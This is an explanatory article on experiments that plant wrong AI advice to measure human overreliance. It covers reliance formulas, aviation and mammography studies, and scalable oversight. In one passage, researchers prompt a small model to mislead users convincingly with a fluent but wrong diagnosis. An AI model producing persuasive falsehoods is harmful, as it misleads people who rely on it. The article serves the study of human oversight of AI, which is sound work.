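# Experiments that give people deliberately wrong AI advice to measure overreliance

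## What these experiments do and why they are run

Researchers run overreliance experiments to measure how often people follow an AI's advice when it is wrong. They give each person items to judge, such as scans, exam questions or factual claims, and show an AI's answer with each one. Some of the answers are wrong, and because the researchers know which, they can separate sensible use of the AI from blind agreement.

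In a single trial, a medical student might read about a 35-year-old woman who has become short of breath. Her lungs are clear, her pulse is regular, and a stethoscope picks up a wide split in the second heart sound. The student has to choose which of five disorders goes with that sign. Next to the question is a chatbot's answer, aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), with the explanation that the condition makes the heart work harder and so changes the timing of its sounds. The explanation is smooth, but the answer is wrong, because the sign belongs to an atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. The researcher records whether the student's answer matches the chatbot's.

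Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) give this question as an illustration in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, but they did not try it on students. They got the false answer by telling GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user as convincingly as it could. Without that instruction, the model usually answers correctly.

In these experiments, the evaluator is the person who must give the final judgment after seeing the AI's advice. Advice is anything the AI offers towards that judgment, such as a bare label, an answer with reasons, an argument for one side, or a critique, which is a written account of what is wrong with a piece of work.

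### Why a good score can hide overreliance

Two people can get the same score with an AI's help while relying on it very differently. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two evaluators who would each score 80 alone use its advice. The first agrees with every answer without reading the questions, so he scores 90 and misses all ten questions the AI got wrong. The second reads everything, corrects five of the AI's mistakes, and wrongly changes five of its correct answers, so she also scores 90. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, he would score 60, well below what he could manage alone, while she would have at least some chance of noticing the AI's errors.

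Counting how often people agree with the AI does not measure overreliance well, because the total includes agreement with both right and wrong advice. It also includes cases where people would have given the same answer without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed the experiments in this field and excluded those that reported only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, leaving 22.

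The remedy is to look at the wrong-advice items separately and measure overreliance, which means following wrong advice when the evaluator could have done better without it. Suppose a chatbot suggests aortic stenosis when the correct answer is a septal defect. A student who knows no cardiology and accepts the suggestion would probably have missed the question anyway, but a student who accepts it when she would otherwise have named the septal defect has overrelied. Hunter and colleagues include this comparison in their definition and point out that many existing measures omit it, counting only how many wrong suggestions people accept. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the evaluator rejects correct advice that would have helped.

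Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. People cannot do this through a general level of trust in the system, because they have to judge each piece of advice separately. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and a person may distrust a system but still rely on it.

### From cockpits to chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others were studying how computerised aids affected pilots. It appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. *Automation Bias*, a later study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the mechanism as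 the use of automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking. It distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not alert them, from commission errors, in which they follow the machine's wrong advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one of the group's experiments, which already had nearly all the parts of a modern overreliance study. In it, 80 undergraduates did a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons to respond to events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a false instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did, so they could have caught every false instruction by checking the gauges.

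On average, the aided students obeyed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and one student obeyed none. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for the students who had only the gauges. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Skitka notes that this score is almost equal to the aid's own reliability of 88%. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have recommended the aid. Afterwards, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, which suggests that they were not credulous.

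Professionals can also follow wrong automated advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which experienced crews received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs that a real fire would produce. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In the same article, Skitka explains that people prefer the least effort, slacken when they share a task, even with a computer, and tend to treat the computer as an authority.

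The format is older than the cockpit studies. Psychologists who study advice between people have long used the judge-advisor framework, in which one person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and may then revise. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace much of the current work on AI to this framework in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, with the AI as the adviser. People usually give human advisers too little weight. They move about 30% of the way towards the other estimate, when moving halfway would generally be more accurate. Researchers should therefore not assume in advance that people will rely too much on AI advice.

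Psychologists used planted wrong answers before AI advice existed. In 1951 Solomon Asch seated one real participant among actors who, on 12 of 18 trials, all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Participants agreed with the actors on roughly a third of those trials. A control group who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, and without that comparison the one-third figure would be hard to interpret.

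The word "overreliance" now covers all kinds of AI systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, links overreliance to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

### Where the wrong advice comes from

An experimenter who needs wrong advice can make it, look for it, or wait for it.

Experimenters can plant an error by editing the AI's output by hand. Hunter and colleagues describe a doctor who inserts one small but important mistake into a chatbot's diagnoses and asks medical students to report whatever looks wrong. Prompting the model to mislead, as in the heart-sound question, is faster and works for many subjects at once. With either method, the experimenter controls the number, location and severity of the errors, and can show every evaluator the same ones. An obvious error fools nobody and a trivial one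 may not be worth catching, so Hunter and colleagues suggest using a range of mistakes where there is no clear threshold for severity. A persistent concern is that planted errors may not resemble the ones an AI makes unprompted.

Researchers can find wrong advice by running the AI on questions with known answers, then mixing some that it gets wrong with some that it gets right. The errors are ones the AI actually made, but the questions are no longer a representative sample. Questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people, so if evaluators do badly on them, researchers cannot attribute this to the advice until they know how people do on the same questions without it. The question set can also become outdated, since a newer model may correctly answer questions that its predecessor missed.

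Waiting for the AI to make mistakes is the most natural of the three methods. Evaluators work with an unmodified AI, and the researchers then compare its advice with the correct answers to find its natural errors, those it made without being prompted to. The mix of right and wrong advice is whatever the AI produces on that material. This method is inefficient when the AI is good. If it is right 95% of the time and each person judges 20 items, a person sees one wrong piece of advice on average, and a study with a hundred evaluators yields about a hundred cases in which someone responds to wrong advice.

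Some researchers simulate the AI, showing participants advice that is presented as an AI's but does not come from one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven did this and 15 used a real system.

### What the experimenter has to decide

The first design choice is how often the advice is wrong, which involves a tradeoff between realism and the number of errors researchers can observe. Skitka's aid gave false instructions on 6 events in 100, which is realistic for a decent tool but leaves only six chances per person to see a commission error. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people worked through sequences of 30 problems with an AI that was right on 71% of them in one version and 64% in an overconfident version, so it was wrong about ten times per sequence. With that many errors, people have plenty of opportunity to learn that the AI is poor, and those who do will start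 checking its advice. An overreliance rate therefore applies only at the error rate used in the experiment, not to a tool that fails once in a hundred times.

In an answer-first design, the evaluator commits to an answer, sees the advice, and may then revise. In a concurrent design, the advice is on the screen from the start. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the answer-first order and four used the concurrent one, with some using both. The answer-first order shows whether the advice changed the answer. If the student had already chosen the septal defect and then switched to aortic stenosis, the advice caused the error, whereas in a concurrent design nobody knows what she would have chosen. But most people outside a laboratory don't write down their own answer before they look at the AI's. Having to do so makes them think, and researchers test forced first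 answers as a way to reduce overreliance, so an answer-first design may well understate the problem.

The unaided baseline is how evaluators perform on the same items with no advice, measured in a separate group or in a separate round with the same people. Skitka could show that her aid caused omission errors because the other half of her students faced the same six events without it. She had no such comparison for the false instructions, because the unaided students received none. Researchers also need the baseline because the AI's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it helps people. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model scored 92% alone, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without it. He concludes that researchers should measure assisted and unassisted clinicians directly, which is sound advice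 for any field where vendors quote a model's accuracy.

Experimenters must also choose what to tell people. Skitka told her student participants that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not, so a false belief about which to trust cannot explain their errors. In a second experiment, she told some participants that they could verify the aid's directions and others that they had to. A third group also learned about the two kinds of error beforehand. If experimenters say nothing about accuracy, the results depend on people's prior impressions of AI, which change from year to year.

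Testers must also decide whether to tell people that a test is under way. Hunter and colleagues want organisations to run such tests on their own staff, much as they send fake phishing emails. They note that people behave more naturally when a test is unannounced, but the risks are greater. For example, a false diagnosis planted during an emergency could hurt someone. For work such as nuclear command, they accept tests only in a separate training environment.

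Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their knowledge. A novice who defers to the AI on a hard question may be acting sensibly, but the same deference would be much more worrying in a specialist.

### Why this matters for supervising AI

Much of the human checking of AI systems consists of rating their outputs. Developers use the ratings to train a model towards the answers people prefer and to test whether the model is good enough. The raters are evaluators in the sense used here. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer the more confident answer whether or not it is correct. They also argue that the problem grows as systems become more capable, because their mistakes are harder to see.

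As the material gets harder, raters increasingly work with a second AI that points out flaws or recommends a verdict. This is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily check themselves. Whether it succeeds depends on what the rater does when the helper is wrong. If the helper misses one bad answer in ten, a rater who always repeats its verdict also misses one in ten, so the human review adds no check. If the ratings are then used in training, they reward the model for the errors the helper missed.

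One response to overreliance is to keep the person's judgment separate from the AI's. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and accepts or rejects it, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Separate judgments gave better results in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. Berger's explanation is that people are not good enough at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

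That strongly supports independent judgment where people can judge the item unaided. Scalable oversight concerns items they cannot judge unaided, so raters have little choice but to use the AI's help and try to tell when it is bad. Researchers cannot directly score how well raters do this when the right answer is unknown, so they substitute questions that are too hard for the raters but whose answers the researchers know.

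## How reliance is calculated from the answers

For each item, researchers record the evaluator's first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer and the correct answer. To calculate reliance, they usually count how often each combination occurs and divide one count by another. Researchers disagree about which items to count, so the same person can seem to overrely heavily under one formula and be too cautious under another.

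In an invented example, an evaluator judges 100 claims as true or false, sees the AI's verdict on each, and answers again. The AI is right on 70 claims. On those 70, she first gets 45 right and 25 wrong, and she corrects 15 of the 25 after seeing the advice. On the other 30, she first gets 15 right and 15 wrong, and she changes six of her right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

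| AI's verdict | Her first answer | Her final answer | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Right (she switched) | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (she did not switch) | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (she did not switch) | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (she switched) | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

She scores 60 before the advice and 69 after it. The AI scores 70 on its own.

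### Agreement

The agreement fraction covers every item:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all items

The evaluator matched the AI on 60 of the claims it got right and 21 of the claims it got wrong, so her agreement fraction is 81%. She could have had the same fraction with a very different score. She overrode the AI 19 times, and she would have scored 89 if it had been wrong each time and 51 if it had been right each time. She overrode it rightly nine times and wrongly ten times, so she finished one point below the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. If people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

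Agreement when the AI is wrong uses only the items with wrong advice:

Agreement when the AI is wrong = final answers that match the AI's wrong advice ÷ items with wrong advice

Here, the final answer matched the wrong advice in 21 of 30 cases, or 70%. Researchers can calculate this rate without asking people for an answer before they see the advice, so it also works when the advice is on the screen from the start. It is the right measure for an organisation that wants to know what share of an AI's errors would get past a human reviewer.

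The rate at which people agree with wrong AI advice is a poor measure of the advice's effect, because they may have already chosen the same wrong answer. For example, if an evaluator agrees with wrong advice on 21 of 30 claims but had chosen the AI's answer on 15 of them before seeing it, the advice misled her on six. It raised her rate of wrong agreement by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. Counting all 21 claims would overstate the advice's effect more than threefold.

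### Items where the first answer differed

To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers can drop the items on which the evaluator already agreed with the AI. The switch fraction does this:

Switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer ÷ items where the first answer differed from the AI's

The evaluator and the AI first disagreed on 40 claims, and the AI was right on 25 of them. She switched on 21 of the 40, so her switch fraction is 52.5%. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used this measure in an experiment with multiple-choice logic questions, and also calculated how often people were right on the disputed items:

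Accuracy where the first answer differed = correct final answers on those items ÷ those items

She was right on 24 of the 40, or 60%. She would have been right on 25 if she had always switched and on 15 if she had never switched.

The switch fraction still combines her 15 good switches with her six bad ones. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues separated them in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) with a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

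RAIR = wrong first answers that the evaluator corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

RSR = correct first answers that the evaluator kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

RAIR is 15 out of 25 and RSR is 9 out of 15, so both are 0.60. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines both measures item by item, so the definitions also cover questions with more than two options. An item is included in RAIR only if the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and in RSR only if the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If the correct answer is C, the evaluator first says A and the AI says B, then switching to B raises the switch fraction but changes neither RAIR nor RSR, because the first answer and the advice were both wrong.

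Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it has the reverse. Anything that makes people more willing to follow advice tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR, so researchers need to report both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the item, but also a lower RSR than no explanation, a drawback that RAIR alone would not have shown.

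According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the two values together let the person and the AI do better as a team than either does alone. The example shows what this demands. The evaluator's final score is

Final score = 45 + 25 × RAIR + 15 × RSR

where 45 is the number of claims that she and the AI both got right from the start. RAIR has the larger weight because the AI was right in 25 of their 40 disagreements. With 0.60 for both, the score is 69. If she kept the two values equal, she would need slightly more than 0.625 on each to beat the AI's 70.

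The formula also gives a score of 70 for always following the AI, one point more than she got by deciding for herself when to follow it. She stopped nine of the AI's 30 errors but kept ten errors of her own that the AI would have corrected. Accuracy counts all of these mistakes equally. If the AI's errors were much more harmful than hers, her checking would have been worthwhile despite the lower score.

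### Answers that are numbers

Some judgments have no switch to count. In the experiment by Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from a fellow participant, and could then revise their own. For answers like these, researchers use the weight of advice, a measure that Fu and Hanaki trace to two papers from 1997 on how people take advice:

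Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A student who first says 40%, sees an estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means the student adopted it completely. People usually move 30% of the way towards a human adviser's estimate, a weight of 0.3. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that weight of advice is the only common reliance measure that extends to answers on a continuous scale.

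The formula breaks down when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers lose those cases, even though the advice may have made the person more certain. Averages can also mislead, since a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group where everybody moved halfway or from one where half the people adopted the advice and half ignored it. Fu and Hanaki therefore ran a second analysis that asked separately whether a student used the advice at all and, if so, how strongly. Students were more likely to use advice that was further from their first estimate, but those who used it gave it less weight.

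The formula does not include the correct answer, so a weight of 0.5 may reflect good or bad judgment. The student who moved from 40% to 55% cut her error from 25 points to 10 if the true proportion is 65%, but raised it from 5 points to 20 if the true proportion is 35%. To measure overreliance with numerical answers, researchers have to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice, or compare errors before and after the advice. Fu and Hanaki found that students' accuracy improved mainly when they relied on high-quality advice.

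### Accepting advice as signal detection

RAIR or RSR can change because people have become better at telling good advice from bad, or because they have become more willing to follow advice of any quality. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two causes. It treats correct advice as the signal, wrong advice as the noise, and accepting advice as saying "yes". The hit rate is the share of correct advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept.

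Sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is 0 for someone who accepts correct and wrong advice equally often, and about 2 for someone who accepts 84% of the correct advice and 16% of the wrong advice. The criterion is negative for someone who leans towards accepting advice and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting it.

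Over all 100 claims, the evaluator's hit rate is 60 out of 70 and her false-alarm rate is 21 out of 30. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.54 and a criterion of about −0.80. By these measures, she is poor at telling good advice from bad and strongly inclined to accept advice of either kind.

Berger and colleagues apply the theory only to items on which the first answer differed from the AI's, because they assume people don't change an answer the AI shares. The hit rate then equals RAIR, which is 0.60, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus RSR, which is 0.40. Sensitivity hardly changes, at 0.51, but the criterion becomes exactly 0, which means the evaluator did not lean either way when her answer differed from the AI's. Her apparent eagerness to accept advice came entirely from the 60 claims on which she had already given the AI's answer. Interpreting a criterion in a paper on AI advice therefore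 requires knowing which items were used to calculate it.

In the ten datasets that Berger's group analysed, people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. These pooled rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63. As Berger concluded, people judged the advice poorly and were also reluctant to take it, although the AI was right in 77% of cases.

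The two numbers correspond to different remedies. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51% of the time, so people would have scored higher by following it more often. In a dataset on the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% alone and the AI 84%, so following it more often would not have helped. People would have improved only by getting much better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues used the model to predict whether people would score higher with the AI as adviser or with independent judgments and a tie-breaker. Its predictions were right in 37 of 41 comparisons.

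In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people recognise bad advice, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice.

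*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection to the task itself. In its example, an analyst decides whether the evidence identifies a suspect, and the criterion is how much evidence the analyst requires before saying yes. People who received an AI recommendation were about as accurate as the others but required less evidence. Measures of accuracy or agreement would not have shown this difference.

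Signal detection estimates are unreliable when there are few wrong-advice items. A person who accepts every wrong item has a false-alarm rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of trials, and a rate of 0 with 0.5 ÷ n. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) used this correction in a study with photographs of safe and dangerous scenes. Skitka's students who obeyed all six false instructions would get a rate of 0.92, which reflects the correction as much as their behaviour. Berger's version also assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong advice vary by the same amount, which nobody can check from a single pair of rates.

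### What an ideal user would have done

None of these measures takes account of whether following the advice was reasonable at the time. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten and nothing about a particular claim suggests that it has made a mistake. If an evaluator accepts the AI's verdict and it turns out to be wrong, her overreliance rate rises, although she had no better option. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, address this by comparing people with an ideal user who has the same item, first answer and advice. The ideal user also knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and always picks the more likely one.

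Guo and colleagues were also responding to a contradiction in the usual way of counting reliance. If people with an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But researchers who then look at the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance. The evaluator in the example gets 69 claims right, between her own 60 and the AI's 70, but 21 of her 31 final errors came from agreeing with a wrong verdict.

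In one framework, a person's reliance level is the switch fraction, the probability that they choose the AI's answer when their first answer differed from it. People overrely if their level is above the ideal user's and underrely if it is below.

The calculation starts with a baseline, which is the score from always following the better of the two sources, the evaluator or the AI. Here the baseline is the AI's score of 70. The benchmark is the ideal user's score. If the claims contained enough evidence to show who was right every time, the ideal user would judge all 40 disagreements correctly and miss only the 15 claims that both the evaluator and the AI got wrong, for a score of 85. This user would follow the AI in 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 62.5%. The evaluator followed it in 52.5%, so she under-relied, even though she agreed with 70% of its wrong verdicts.

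She finished 16 points below the benchmark, and Guo and colleagues divide such a gap into two losses. An ideal user who had to follow the AI in exactly 21 disagreements, as she did, would choose 21 claims the AI got right, miss four others it got right, and score 81. The four points between 85 and 81 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too seldom. The other 12 points, from 81 to 69, are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, here 15 points. The results are 0.27 and 0.80, which add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline.

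A benchmark of 85 is high because it assumes the ideal user is certain about every claim. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar items and let the ideal user know only how well people and the AI do in each group. In the extreme case, the ideal user cannot tell one disagreement from another and knows only that the AI is right in 62.5% of them. The best policy is then to follow the AI every time, which scores 70. The evaluator's reliance level of 52.5% is too low by this standard as well. But she could tell the cases apart to some extent, since she was right on 24 of the 40 disputed claims and would have been right on about 20 if she had picked her 21 switches at random.

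Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, on the fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little from the participants' opinions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was badly suited to testing whether a person and an AI can beat the AI alone. In the second, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not help, and the original researchers blamed overreliance. People did follow the AI more than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

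In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, both as a probability and as a yes or no. They did better when giving probabilities, so the answer format can affect how well people seem to use the advice.

Planted errors test evaluators properly only if the material or the evaluators' own knowledge gives them a fair chance to notice the errors. If an experimenter changes one number in a report and nothing else reveals the change, even an ideal user will accept it, so a high rate of agreement on such items is weak evidence of carelessness.

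The framework's ideal user knows how reliable the person and the AI are, but real participants know only what the experimenter tells them and what they learn during the experiment, so part of any shortfall may come from a lack of information. The benchmark also needs a first answer for every item. It allows only a choice between that answer and the AI's, so it cannot credit someone who considers both and finds a better third answer.

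### Reliance curves

A single reliance rate averages over conditions in which evaluators should behave differently. A reliance curve plots how often they follow the advice against another variable, such as the AI's accuracy, its stated confidence, or the item's position in the series.

Researchers can plot reliance against the AI's accuracy by grouping the items, perhaps by topic, so that the AI is right on 50% of one group, 70% of another and 90% of a third. A flat curve means that people follow the AI as often where it is weak as where it is strong, while a rising curve means that they adjust to its accuracy. Researchers should plot the switch fraction rather than plain agreement, because if some topics are easier, people and the AI will both do well on them, and agreement will rise even among people who ignore the advice.

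On the ideal-user view, the best curve stays low while the evaluator's own answer is more likely to be right, then jumps to the top. A diagonal curve, with people following the AI 80% of the time where it is right 80% of the time, gives less accurate answers. Suppose that when the AI and the evaluator disagree on a topic, the AI is right 80% of the time and the evaluator is right the other 20%, and she cannot tell which cases it gets right. If she always follows the AI, she will be right 80% of the time. If she follows it on a random 80% of those items, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Ideal behaviour produces a gradual slope only to the extent that people can tell individual cases apart or differ in skill.

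When reliance is plotted against the AI's stated confidence, a flat curve means that people disregard that confidence. A rising curve is good only if the stated confidence indicates how likely the AI is to be right. The overconfident AI in *Adjust for Trust* could have produced a rising curve among people it was misleading.

When reliance is plotted against position in the series, a flat curve may be sensible. If the AI's accuracy does not change, a well-calibrated evaluator should move towards the right level of reliance as she learns how good the AI is, and then stay there. If the AI suddenly gets worse halfway through, her curve should drop. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies use fixed measures and that how reliance grows or declines over time is under-explored.

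Researchers can also plot reliance against the evaluator's own confidence. In an experiment with visual reasoning puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had given their own answer the lowest of five confidence ratings, and 35.9% of the time when they had given it the highest. This pattern is reasonable if people's more confident answers are more often right. The experiment had 27 participants, and the researchers devised this analysis after seeing the data, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

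Curves relating reliance to accuracy have no standard definition, so a reader can't tell from the name which kind a paper has drawn. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a "calibration curve" that plots how often people rely on an AI against how often it is correct, using controlled studies with planted errors. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) plots an "accuracy–reliance curve", with reliance on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of the final decisions on the vertical. It comes from a mathematical model of workers who follow the AI first on the tasks where their own judgment is weakest. Accuracy rises as they follow it on more tasks, peaks when they reach tasks on which they are as good as the AI, and then falls.

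### One name, several formulas

Studies also measure overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found no agreed set of measures in the 22 experiments they examined. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen an overreliance rate, eight an under-reliance rate, and eight the agreement fraction. Ten reported RAIR, and nine of those also reported RSR. Only two reported both an overreliance rate and RAIR, so most results given as overreliance rates cannot be compared directly with those given as RAIR.

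Raees and Papangelis trace the split to rival ideas of what reliance is. Ten of the experiments take the "traditional" view, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and count only cases in which the person and the AI differed and one of them was right. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. In the example, the 15 claims that the evaluator and the AI both got wrong count as overreliance under the traditional view and as "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view. Schemmer's approach leaves them out.

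Papers that report an "overreliance" rate calculate it in different ways. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) divides the number of wrong final answers on wrong-advice items by the number of such items. *Adjust for Trust* counts how often people switched to a wrong answer after disagreeing with a wrong AI, and divides by the number of those disagreements. The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review counts only correct answers that people gave up, and divides by all disagreements. Each source has a matching formula for underreliance, and the three pairs of formulas give different results for the example.

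| Source of the formulas | Overreliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| *Are You Really Sure?* | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |
| *Adjust for Trust* | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% |
| Raees and Papangelis | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% |

The evaluator's answers are the same in all three rows. She seems to accept far too much with the formulas in the top row, her two kinds of error balance with those in the middle row, and she seems somewhat too stubborn with those in the bottom row. Two experiments that report overreliance of 70% and 15% may therefore have observed identical behaviour, and readers can compare them only if they know what each researcher divided by.

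All of these formulas also assume that the advice is a single answer, either right or wrong, which the evaluator accepts or rejects. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed the measures mostly on classification tasks like this and have barely explored what to use for generated text. A chatbot's reply may contain nine sound statements and one false one, and it may influence a person through its framing over several turns of conversation. The existing formulas count a person who accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation as not having relied on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the person's final version, tracking reliance from turn to turn, or checking later whether people achieved what they wanted.

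## Doctors given planted wrong readings and diagnoses

Radiologists sort scans into a few fixed categories, so an experimenter can attach a wrong category to a scan and count how many radiologists repeat it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The AI was fake, and the researchers knew which categories were wrong.

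### Wrong categories on mammograms

The categories come from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means the radiologist sees nothing abnormal, and category 2 means a harmless finding. Category 3 means a finding that is probably harmless, usually followed by another scan after a few months. Category 4 means a suspicious finding and category 5 one that is very likely cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy. A suggestion that is too low can therefore delay the discovery of a cancer, and one that is too high can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

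The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The interface also looked like working software. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, includes pictures of the screen for loading a mammogram and a heatmap that radiologists could turn off.

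| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists were right two or three times on average. The very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, were right five or six times. Dratsch told RSNA that his team had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced radiologists in particular, and was surprised by the effect on the very experienced ones.

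When the screen showed the correct category, each group still rated about a fifth of the mammograms wrongly, so the radiologists did not copy every suggestion. If the percentages describe the second set of 40, the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right overall and the inexperienced ones about 62%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. On these mammograms, they averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

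The experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without advice. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If these readers would have rated half of all the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest, which would widen the gap. If the readers would have rated only 30% of those correctly unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 10 points.

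Some harm is still very likely, because an accuracy of 19.8% is about what random choice among five categories would produce, and trained radiologists should do better than that unaided. However, the scoring may exaggerate the medical consequences. A reader who chose category 4 when the correct answer was 5 was marked wrong, but the patient would normally have had a biopsy either way.

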